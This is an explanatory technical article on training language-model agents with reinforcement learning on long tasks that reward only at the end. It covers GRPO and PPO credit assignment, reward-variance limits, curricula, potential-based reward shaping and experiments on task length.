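# Sparse rewards and training stability in long text-based agent tasks

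## How a language model is trained on a text task that pays only at the end

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers now use it to train language models on tasks that take many steps. The model reads a description of a situation, writes an action as text, reads what happened and writes the next action, sometimes for fifty rounds. Many of these tasks give one reward at the end, for success or failure. The training method must then work out from that single reward which of the model's many actions helped, a problem called *credit assignment*. A run that improves at first may also permanently lose its gains later, which researchers call *collapse*.

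Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built *ALFWorld*, one of the standard tasks, by taking household chores from a 3D simulator and making a matching text game for each one. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes a full attempt at one of these games by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after training. The goal was to "heat some egg and put it in countertop". The opening text placed the model in the middle of a kitchen and listed what was there, including nine cabinets, thirteen drawers, six stove burners, two countertops, a fridge and a microwave, but did not mention an egg.

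The model first went to the fridge, opened it and found a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato. It tried countertop 1, which had no egg either, and then countertop 2, which had three. It took an egg, went to the microwave, opened it, heated the egg and walked back to countertop 1. Its tenth action, putting the egg down, completed the task.

An *episode*, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to success, failure or the step limit, which is 50 actions in ALFWorld. A task's *horizon* is the number of actions it needs or allows. An action that does not work, such as taking an object that is not there, produces only the reply "Nothing happens".

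At each step of Feng and colleagues' version, the model receives the goal, the number of steps so far, its last two observations and actions, the current observation and a list of available actions. It writes some reasoning and then one action, in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 50-step episode can exceed 20,000 tokens. ALFWorld has six types of chore and 3,553 training tasks. Shridhar and colleagues also set aside 140 test tasks in rooms that appear in training, with the objects rearranged, and 134 in new rooms.

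WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests, such as one for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather and cost less than 90 dollars. The model searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size and colour, and ends the episode by buying something.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In a transcript in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), a language model receives the grid as rows of characters, with P for the player, X for a box and O for a target, and replies with moves such as Right and Up.

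### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle called an iteration. The settings below are from Feng and colleagues' work on ALFWorld and WebShop. Many later papers on the two tasks use the same settings, partly because they build on the same published code.

1. The current model plays a batch of 128 episodes. The program draws 16 tasks and starts eight copies of each from the same state, which gives 16 *groups* of 8. The model plays each copy separately. Its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is, stands at 1.0, so the eight attempts usually differ.
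2. A fixed rule scores each episode: 10 for success, 0 for failure, and minus 0.1 for every invalid action along the way.
3. The program turns the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better an episode or an action did than some reference level.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty on drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, usually the one that training started from, restrains the change.
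5. At intervals, the model plays separate test tasks at a lower temperature, 0.4, and the program records how many it completes. Nothing from these episodes goes into the update.

Feng and colleagues ran 150 iterations of 128 episodes, or 19,200 training episodes in total. Episodes can last up to 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, so one ALFWorld iteration can require 6,400 replies from the model. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses batches of 128 episodes, but divides them into 8 groups of 16.

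### The policy gradient

Step 4 rests on a formula from the 1990s, the policy gradient. Write θ for the model's parameters, τ for an episode and R(τ) for its total reward. Write π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the model produces token aₜ after the text sₜ. Training tries to raise the average of R(τ) over the episodes that the model would play. The gradient of that average, the direction in which to move θ, is

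∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]

Here E means the average over episodes, and the sum runs over every token the model wrote. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that would make that token more likely in that place. The formula multiplies each token's change by the reward of the whole episode and adds up the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes this version, known as REINFORCE, as the simplest policy-gradient method.

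The simulator's probabilities do not appear in the formula. The probability of an episode is the product of the model's token probabilities and the simulator's response probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The simulator's terms in the sum do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. The method therefore works even when the simulator cannot be differentiated, as with a household game or a shopping site. The simulator's text still affects training, because the model's token probabilities depend on it.

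With rewards of 10 and 0, the formula makes every token of a successful episode more likely, while failed episodes produce no update. Training programs therefore subtract a reference level from the reward. As long as that level does not depend on the token in question, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make individual estimates much less noisy. The result, called the advantage and written Âₜ, replaces R(τ) in the formula. Its sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

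Zhang gives the textbook definition of the advantage as Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average reward the model can expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the average reward it can expect after taking action a there. Suppose a model standing at countertop 2 finishes the egg task four times out of ten, so V is 4, and seven times out of ten once it has picked up an egg, so Q is 7. Picking up the egg then has an advantage of 3. Nobody knows these averages in practice, and the main algorithms differ in how they estimate them.

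### A critic or a group

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict V(s). The critic learns by regression: training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that the episode went on to earn. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, set out how the predictions become advantages:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁

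The first line compares the prediction before a step with the reward rₜ for that step plus the prediction after it. The discount γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. When the only reward comes at the end, rₜ is zero until the last step, so with γ at 1 each earlier δₜ is the change in the critic's prediction. In the egg episode, a good critic's prediction would rise when the eggs came into view on countertop 2, and the move that revealed them would receive credit for the rise.

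The second line adds the later changes, weighted by λ, which is between 0 and 1. A higher λ makes the estimate depend less on the critic and more on what happened, which reduces bias but adds noise. Wang and colleagues set both γ and λ to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and for a task with one final reward the advantage is R(τ) − V(sₜ), the final reward minus what the critic expected at that point. Most implementations calculate the advantage for every token, but Li and colleagues propose treating a whole reply as one action, with one prediction per reply.

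PPO also limits each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the model played the episode. Li and colleagues clipped this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the ratio reaches the limit in the direction that the token's advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective.

A critic is expensive. It is typically about as large as the model in training, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out. The same paper adds that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Its alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), keeps the clipping and drops the critic. The reference level is now the average reward of the group:

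Âᵢ = (R(τᵢ) − mean) / std

R(τᵢ) is the total reward of episode i, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are those of the rewards in its group. If a group has eight attempts at the egg task, of which two succeed and six fail, with no invalid actions, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.33. Each success receives an advantage of (10 − 2.5) / 4.33, or about 1.73, and each failure receives about −0.58.

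*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, where one reply is the whole attempt. In a game of many steps, the formula still produces one advantage per episode, and every token in the episode receives it. If the egg episode were one of the two successes, picking up the egg and opening the fridge that had no egg in it would both receive an advantage of 1.73. A failed attempt that found the egg and then ran out of steps would receive −0.58 on every step, including the one that found the egg.

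Papers use the name GRPO for slightly different formulas. Zhang writes the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation. A closely related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), also omits the division and compares each episode with the average of the others in its group. Feng and colleagues show that RLOO's advantages equal GRPO's undivided advantages multiplied by a constant, which is 8/7 in a group of eight. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this constant. Their method, GiGPO, keeps the episode-level advantage and adds a second advantage for individual steps.

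Programs also differ in how they feed an episode to the model. Wang and colleagues train on one long text that joins all the observations and replies. Feng and colleagues treat each step as a separate example with a short history attached. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does the same, because the joined text grows too long over many steps. GRPO gives every step of an episode the same advantage under either arrangement.

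### The two curves, and sparse and dense reward

Papers usually track a training run with one or both of two curves. The *training reward* is the average reward of the episodes used for the current update, including penalties and any added rewards. Suppose that 32 of the 128 episodes in a batch succeed and that the model makes three invalid actions per episode on average. If success earns 10, failure earns 0 and each invalid action earns −0.1, the training reward is 2.5 − 0.3, or 2.2. It can be plotted at every iteration without running extra episodes.

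The *validation success rate* is the share of separate test episodes that the model completes, measured at intervals. Penalties don't affect it, so an episode with ten invalid actions still counts as a success if it ends with the egg on the countertop. Test conditions vary between papers. Wang and colleagues use 256 fixed starting prompts for each task and a temperature of 0.5, while Feng and colleagues use a temperature of 0.4. On WebShop, Yao and colleagues score each purchase between 0 and 1 by how well the product matches the request in type, attributes, options and price. Only a score of exactly 1 counts as a success. Feng and colleagues instead train with a reward of either 10 or 0, but they report the average score alongside the success rate.

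A *terminal reward* is one that arrives only when the episode ends. Rewards are *sparse* if most steps give no reward and *dense* if many or all steps give one. He and colleagues define their setting as strictly terminal, with a reward only at the final step. The rule that gives 10 for completing the task, 0 for any other valid action and minus 0.1 for an invalid action is slightly looser, because it penalizes invalid actions immediately. Fifty invalid actions would subtract 5 points, half the reward for success.

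Sokoban is harder to classify as sparse or dense. Wang and colleagues' version gives 10 for solving the puzzle and 1 for a box on its target, and subtracts 1 for a box off target and 0.1 for every move. The model therefore receives a reward at every step, which makes the reward dense by the definition above, but Li and colleagues describe Sokoban as a task with a time penalty and a sparse terminal reward. Both descriptions are reasonable. The 0.1 penalty is the same for good and bad moves, so it encourages short solutions without indicating which moves lead to one.

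*DeepSeekMath* describes one way to produce informative dense rewards for GRPO. A separate model scores every step of a solution, and the program normalises those scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so two tokens in the same attempt can receive different advantages.

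## Theory: why one reward at the end gives weak credit

A model that makes few mistakes can still fail most long tasks. Suppose it gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step makes the episode fail. Its chance of success over n steps is then 0.9^n. The table applies this to the usual batch of 128 episodes in 16 groups of eight.

| Steps | Chance that an episode succeeds | Chance that a whole group of eight fails | Average successes per batch |
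|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 45 |
| 30 | 4.2% | 71% | 5.4 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% | 0.7 |

When a task takes 50 steps, about half of all batches contain no success. To succeed on half of these tasks, the model would have to get 98.6% of its steps right.

### Groups in which every episode scores the same

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. If all eight episodes fail without penalties, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) An *all-fail group* therefore adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, and neither does a group in which all eight succeed. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) is named after this effect and warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while it happens. Collapse here means the loss of one group's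 signal, which can occur without any fall in reward.

If every episode in a group of n succeeds with the same probability p, the chance that all n have the same outcome is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this formula to find the success rate below which most groups have identical outcomes and so give no gradient. For groups of eight the rate is about 8.3%, and a model that gets 90% of its steps right falls below it at 24 steps. For groups of 16 the rate is about 4.2%, and the same model falls below it at 30 steps. Larger groups help less than this suggests, because the same number of episodes then covers fewer tasks. At 30 steps, 128 episodes give on average 4.7 groups with at least one success if split into groups of eight, and 4.0 if split into groups of 16.

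*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to prove that uniform groups are more common when tasks differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds half the time on every task, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight are uniform. If it succeeds 95% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the rest, its average is still 50%, but 66% of its groups are uniform.

Uniform groups are common in mathematics training, where each attempt is a single reply. The same paper found that 69% of 800 logged groups of four were uniform. *EP-GRPO* (2026) trained with groups of eight and found no reward variance in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps, with the share rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. These figures include all-success groups, so a rising share can also mean that the model is mastering more problems.

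The signal disappears because GRPO takes its reference level from the group. With a fixed reference level instead, every token in an all-fail group gets a negative advantage, and the update makes all eight failed attempts less likely. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proves that such updates reduce the chance that a whole group fails. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the paper's simplest rule reached 73.8% accuracy with groups of four, compared with 28.4% for the usual group mean without division by the standard deviation. With groups of eight the gap was much smaller, at 85.8% and 81.7%. Making eight failed attempts less likely doesn't show the model what would have worked, and a 50-step game has many more ways to fail than a short maths problem.

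If penalties for invalid actions differ slightly between failed episodes, the standard deviation of rewards in an all-fail group is tiny but not zero, and dividing by it can produce a large update. This case is covered in a later section.

### One success in eight

A group with one success and seven failures is typical at 20 steps, where the success rate is 12%. With 10 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 3.31. GRPO's formula gives:

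Success: (10 − 1.25) / 3.31 ≈ +2.65

Each failure: (0 − 1.25) / 3.31 ≈ −0.38

Every step of the successful episode receives +2.65, including wasted steps such as opening the fridge with no egg in it.

Every step of the seven failures receives −0.38, so the update discourages right and wrong steps equally. If the model stays 90% accurate after a mistake, a failed 20-step episode contains on average 2.3 wrong steps and 17.7 right ones, so the seven failures contain about 16 wrong steps and 124 right ones.

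The rarer the success, the larger its advantage. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the size as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of the group that succeeds. A single success in a group of 16 would receive 3.87. Without division by the standard deviation, a success with a reward of 1 could never receive an advantage above 1. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the reverse effect when a model is nearly perfect. With seven successes and one failure, each success receives +0.38 and the failure receives −2.65.

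Over many groups, these errors tend to cancel. Right steps occur in successful episodes more often than wrong steps do, so the average update still favours them. But this effect is small compared with the noise. In the 20-step example, getting the first step right raises the chance of success from 12.2% to 13.5%. With a reward of 1 for success, that step has a true advantage of about 0.014. The episode rewards that the program uses to estimate it have a standard deviation of 0.33, about 24 times the advantage. At 50 steps, the standard deviation is about 125 times the advantage.

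### The uniform-credit theorem

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved that GRPO must give the same advantage to every token in an episode. Their theorem assumes that:

- the only reward comes at the end;
- the discount γ is 1;
- the reference level is the average reward of episodes from the same starting point.

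With no intermediate rewards and no discounting, the reward still to come at every token is the final reward. The program subtracts the same group mean at every token, so the difference cannot depend on the token's position. The analysis leaves out clipping, the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, and the division by the standard deviation, none of which would restore credit for individual steps.

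The credit is uniform because the only reward comes at the end and every step is compared with one baseline taken from the starting point. The paper's abstract attributes the uniformity to the final reward alone, which is too strong. With the same single reward, a PPO critic can produce an advantage, R(τ) − V(sₜ), that changes during the episode as the critic's prediction changes.

Uniform credit does more harm as episodes get longer. Zhang cites a software-repair set-up in which attempts averaged 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

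Because the advantage is constant within an episode, the update has a simple form. Write ψ for the sum of ∇ log π over an episode's tokens, which is the direction that makes the whole episode more likely. For a group of n episodes with k successes, rewards of 1 and 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the gradient is

ĝ = (k/n) · (1 − k/n) · (ψ̄₊ − ψ̄₋)

Here ψ̄₊ is the average of ψ over the successes and ψ̄₋ the average over the failures. The update moves the model towards its average success and away from its average failure. With one success, the average success is a single episode, including anything that happened in it by accident. The factor in front is 0.25 when four of eight episodes succeed, 0.11 when one succeeds and 0 when none or all do. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces the factor with its square root, giving 0.5, 0.33 and 0.

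Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO's gradients are sparse because the size of the update grows with the spread of rewards, so only tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails contribute. They call this a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. For a 50-step task under the arithmetic above, though, only 4% of groups contain both successes and failures.

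They also trained Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, with groups of two, four and eight attempts at the same problem, and measured how many independent directions the attempts' contributions to the gradient spanned. The effective number stayed near two for every group size, although a group of eight allows up to seven. This was unavoidable for groups of two. For larger groups, they only hypothesize that the cause is similarity between attempts at the same problem. Larger groups still learned faster.

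Adding step rewards to GRPO does not by itself produce step-level credit. GRPO sums an episode's rewards before comparing the episode with its group, so a reward for action 5 raises the advantage of actions 1 and 30 equally. At a late step, the advantage includes rewards from earlier steps, and it uses the average reward expected from the starting point instead of from the current situation. The model's choice at that step cannot change either quantity, so both cancel in the average gradient, as a reference level does. Mishra and colleagues call the resulting error a bias, but in practice it adds noise, which can grow with the length of the episode.

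### Reward variance limits the gradient

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, proved a limit that applies to any reward:

‖g(x)‖ ≤ √RV(x) · √E[‖s‖²]

In this formula, x is a task's starting situation, and g(x) is the average gradient that the task reward produces there. Double bars mean the length of a vector. RV(x) is the variance of the total reward over episodes that start from x. The vector s, written ψ above, is the gradient of the log-probability of a whole episode. E[‖s‖²] is its average squared length, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters affect what the model writes.

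The gradient is the average of the advantage times s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the square root of the average squared advantage times the square root of the average squared length of s. The average squared advantage is the variance of the reward because the reference level is the mean reward.

For rewards of 1 and 0, RV(x) is p(1 − p). Its square root is at most 0.5, when half the episodes succeed. In the table's examples it is 0.48 at 10 steps, 0.20 at 30 and 0.07 at 50. Low variance guarantees a weak gradient, but the gradient can also be weak when variance is high, because rewards can differ through luck. This limit on the gradient is loose for long tasks. In the stepwise model, the gradient for any one step is proportional to the success rate, which falls 68-fold between 10 and 50 steps, while the square root of the variance falls less than sevenfold.

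The limit applies to advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation. Dividing by it cancels the variance term in any group that has both successes and failures, so such a group still produces a strong update even when success is very rare. However, the number of these groups shrinks with length.

The paper also shows that the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimated gradient is at most √n · √RV(x) / σ(x), where n is the group size and σ(x) measures the randomness that remains in the reward once the episode is known. This limit matters when a noisy judge scores the episodes. If a fixed rule always gives the same episode the same score, σ(x) is zero and the formula sets no limit.

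Wang, Gui and colleagues also measured real gradients. They sorted tasks into six equal buckets by reward variance. The gradient from the task reward grew from each bucket to the next, while the gradient from the regularisation terms (the penalty for drifting from the reference copy and a bonus for entropy) stayed flat. When a group's rewards do not vary, only those terms move the model. In a simple random-walk model, even updates without a consistent direction move the parameters away from their starting point, and the expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of updates. The paper uses the imbalance between the two gradients to explain *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning stops depending on the situation in front of it.

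### How many episodes a useful update needs

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, calculated how the batch must grow with the length of the task. In their model, a task has H steps, and the model gets step j right with probability qⱼ, provided that all earlier steps were right. This probability is the product of a basic skill p, which all steps share, and a reliability σⱼ for keeping track of the work at depth j. The chance of getting the first h steps right is the product of their probabilities:

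s_h = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_h

The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. One block of parameters controls the basic skill, and each depth has its own block for reliability.

How much an update helps depends on its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared error of the batch's estimate. In their formula, a ratio of 1 gives half the improvement of a noise-free gradient. For a long task with one final reward, the ratio is roughly N · s_H, where N is the number of episodes in the batch and s_H is the probability of succeeding at a task of H steps. A ratio of 1 therefore requires about one success per batch on average. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and must get every step right to succeed, this takes about 24 episodes at 30 steps, 190 at 50 steps and 38,000 at 100 steps. The number grows tenfold with about every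 22 extra steps.

Even a noise-free gradient improves the policy less as the task gets longer. At a fixed learning rate, the improvement from each update is proportional to the square of the success rate, so it is 68 times smaller for a 50-step task than for a 30-step task.

The reason becomes clearer if one splits the chance of success around some step k:

s_H = (chance of reaching step k without a mistake) × q_k × T

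A correct step k earns the final reward only if every later step also goes right. The probability of this, T, is tiny for early steps of a long task. Motwani and colleagues analyse two ways of removing T.

A *curriculum* starts training on tasks cut to one step and moves from length k to k + 1 once the model gets step k right with probability 1 − ε. At length k, step k is the last, so T is 1. The earlier steps are already reliable, so most episodes reach step k. For the model to succeed on the whole task with probability c, the error rate ε at each step must be about −ln(c)/H, which is 1.4% for a 50% success rate at 50 steps. The batch must be large enough to include these rare errors, so its size grows as 1/ε, in proportion to H rather than exponentially.

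A dense reward keeps the full-length task but gives a reward of 1 after each step as long as every step so far has been correct. The program credits step k with the rewards from step k onwards. If the earlier steps were correct, a correct step k earns at least 1 even if the model fails later, and a wrong one earns nothing. In the signal-to-noise formula, this replaces T with a quantity that stays between fixed limits however long the task is. The formula still depends on the chance of reaching step k. The model therefore learns at the furthest step it reaches reliably, and this frontier moves forward as the model improves. The curriculum produces the same frontier by lengthening the task.

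Motwani and colleagues therefore treat the two methods as equivalent, because the batch size and the gain per update scale with length in the same way. But the dense reward needs a perfect check after every step and a training algorithm that credits each step only with later rewards, which standard GRPO does not do. The curriculum instead needs shorter tasks that match the opening steps of the long one, with a way to check each of them. Mixing all lengths equally from the start also works in the theoretical model, but it takes about H times as long because only one update in H trains the length currently being learned. The paper tests the idea on chains of maths problems, which a later section covers.

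### Step rewards that leave the task unchanged

A badly chosen step reward can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at its goal. A designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so riding back and forth earns 1 per round trip. With no discount and no time limit, doing this forever earns more than reaching the goal. The slides also quote a similar 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle circled its starting point because its trainers rewarded progress and did not punish retreat.

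Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), the *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They prove that adding F does not change which policies (rules for choosing actions) are best. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses it. The total reward for the round trip is −2, the same as without the extra rewards.

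The proof for a complete episode is a sum in which almost everything cancels. With γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. With γ below 1, the discounted sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). No action can change the starting state, so Φ(s₀) shifts the total equally for every episode that starts there.

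The end state does depend on the model's actions, so its potential Φ can change which policy looks best, as Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In his example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any discount above about 0.1, the extra reward from shaping makes the first ending look better. Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit, prevents this.

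The egg task illustrates this result. Let Φ be 3 while the model holds a cold egg, 6 while it holds a hot one and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. Picking up the egg gives a reward of 3, putting it down again gives −3 and heating it gives 3. Finishing the task gives 10 − 6 = 4. A successful episode still totals 10, and an episode that runs out of steps while the model holds a hot egg totals 3 + 3 − 6 = 0.

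The Sokoban rewards from the RAGEN experiments come close to this form. If the 1 is for pushing a box onto a target and the minus 1 is for pushing it off, then Φ is the number of boxes on targets. But that number does not return to zero when the episode ends, so a failed episode with one of two boxes on its target keeps an extra point.

The potential Φ must depend only on the state. A bonus that depends on the action, or on how likely the current model was to choose it, does not generally cancel over the episode. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a language-model agent's state can be the whole history of the attempt, so Φ can depend on which cabinets the model has already opened.

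Potentials that change during training need more care. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one that changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 extension of the theorem to justify improving the potential throughout training. Both positions are compatible with the form in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), where each step adds the newest version's value for the state it reaches and the next step subtracts that same value. These values also cancel within every episode when a program scores each batch with a single frozen version of the potential.

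The theorem implies that the extra rewards have no effect in GRPO when γ = 1. All episodes in a group start from the same state, so a correct potential adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every episode's total reward. Subtracting the group mean removes this constant and leaves the advantages unchanged.

The potential helps only if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it. The credit for step t is then R(τ) − Φ(sₜ), so the potential acts as a critic. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the best achievable average reward from each state, which is close to what a good critic predicts.

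The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma notes that theoretical work covers whether the new rewards preserve the best policy much more fully than when they make it easier to find. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form of step reward preserves the best policy in every environment. Other step rewards can still preserve it in a particular game, but researchers have to check each case.

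### What these results assume

The arithmetic assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. In the *H1* experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single maths problems but only 35.1% of chains of two, compared with the 68.5% expected if errors were independent. Real success can therefore fall faster with length than the table suggests.

The success rate can also fall much more slowly, because the arithmetic assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. In ALFWorld, opening the wrong cabinet usually only wastes a step. Consider a chore that needs 10 right actions within a limit of 50, where a wrong action only wastes a step. A model that chooses the right action just 30% of the time would finish it in about 96% of episodes. If every mistake were fatal, it would succeed about six times in a million. The step limit is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless we also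 know how many steps the task needs and the effect of a mistake. Sokoban is closer to the table, because one push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

Motwani and colleagues assume that training on short tasks cannot change the reliability of later steps. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, so training on step 3 may improve or reduce reliability at step 30. Their comparison with dense rewards also assumes a checker that is always correct.

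Zhang shows that when some information is hidden, a record of texts, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines the action and every recorded episode succeeds. The record would look the same whether the action raised or lowered the chance of success. Restoring the environment to the same hidden state and trying another action would show which is true. The episodes in a GRPO group share only their starting state, so they are usually in different situations after the first few actions.

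## Controlled experiments that vary task length and reward density

In theory, a long task with one final reward is hard to learn because the model may succeed too rarely or because the update may spread the credit for each success over too many actions. More episodes, easier starting tasks or partial credit would help with rare success, while fixing the credit problem requires advantages that differ from step to step. Lengthening a task usually makes both problems worse, so an experiment that changes only the length cannot separate their effects.

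### More actions under the same rules

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that share the same decision rules and kind of reasoning but need different numbers of actions. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable. Comparing a household game with a shopping site, for example, could not isolate the effect of length, because the rules and texts would also differ.

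Kim and colleagues then shortened the tasks. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two methods: macro actions, which bundle several steps into one, and subgoals, which break the overall goal into parts. Both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle about moving vehicles to free one car. Models trained on the shortened tasks also did better on longer versions without further training, which they call *horizon generalisation*.

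They attribute the instability to both rare success and credit spread over many steps. Their design separates task length from reasoning difficulty, but it does not separate these two effects of length.

In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report success rates on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. A valid action fills at most one cell, so the number of empty cells is the minimum number of actions needed to solve the puzzle. The only reward came at the end. For each puzzle length, they trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 32 puzzles and tested it on 32 others.

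| Success rate on test puzzles | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |

PPO did better than GRPO at five cells but destroyed the model's ability at 15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this failure to the critic, which could not learn reliable predictions from the final reward alone. GRPO still gained 30 points at 15 cells, so one final reward was enough to learn from at that length. It learned slowly at first, though, with episodes that often ran to the limit of 45 actions and began to get shorter only around step 60.

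Rare success could explain the slow start. If all puzzles were equally hard, a model that solves 10.4% of them at 15 cells would fail all eight attempts in 42% of groups. That share would be 5% at ten cells and close to zero at five. Diffuse credit could also explain it, because each success spreads credit over at least three times as many actions at 15 cells as at five.

The results also depend on factors other than length. The GRPO figures come from training at a temperature of 1. A second GRPO run, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a narrower choice of tokens, reached 44.8% at ten cells instead of 67.7%. Each test puzzle is worth about three percentage points, and the reported spread comes from repeated tests, so it does not measure how much the result would change with a new training seed.

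### Starting with short chains

Motwani and colleagues used chains of school maths problems from GSM8K to test their theory that a curriculum avoids exponential growth in the training samples needed for longer tasks. The answer to each problem supplies a number in the next. In one example, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the length of a letter. The model writes one reply, and a program checks only the final answer.

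One run trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The other runs in the table used the same amount of computing.

| Accuracy on test chains | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
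| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths, mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Lengths in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training directly on chains of five left the model worse at them than before, while the staged run nearly tripled its accuracy. The number of chains solved was small, however. The reported percentages are consistent with the model solving 12 of 336 test chains before training and 33 after the staged run.

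The model made most of its gain on chains of five before it had trained on any. It already solved 9.2% of them after the stage with chains of four, and the last stage added only 0.6 points. Assuming equal difficulty, a group of eight attempts at a chain of five would contain no success about 75% of the time before training and about 46% of the time after the fourth stage. Training on shorter chains therefore made success common enough to provide a signal at the next length, as the theory predicts.

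The staged run also did better on lengths it never trained on. It solved 3.5% of chains of six, 3.2% of chains of seven and 2.2% of chains of eight, compared with 0%, 0.8% and 0% for the original model. This resembles the horizon generalisation that Kim and colleagues found, but at much lower success rates.

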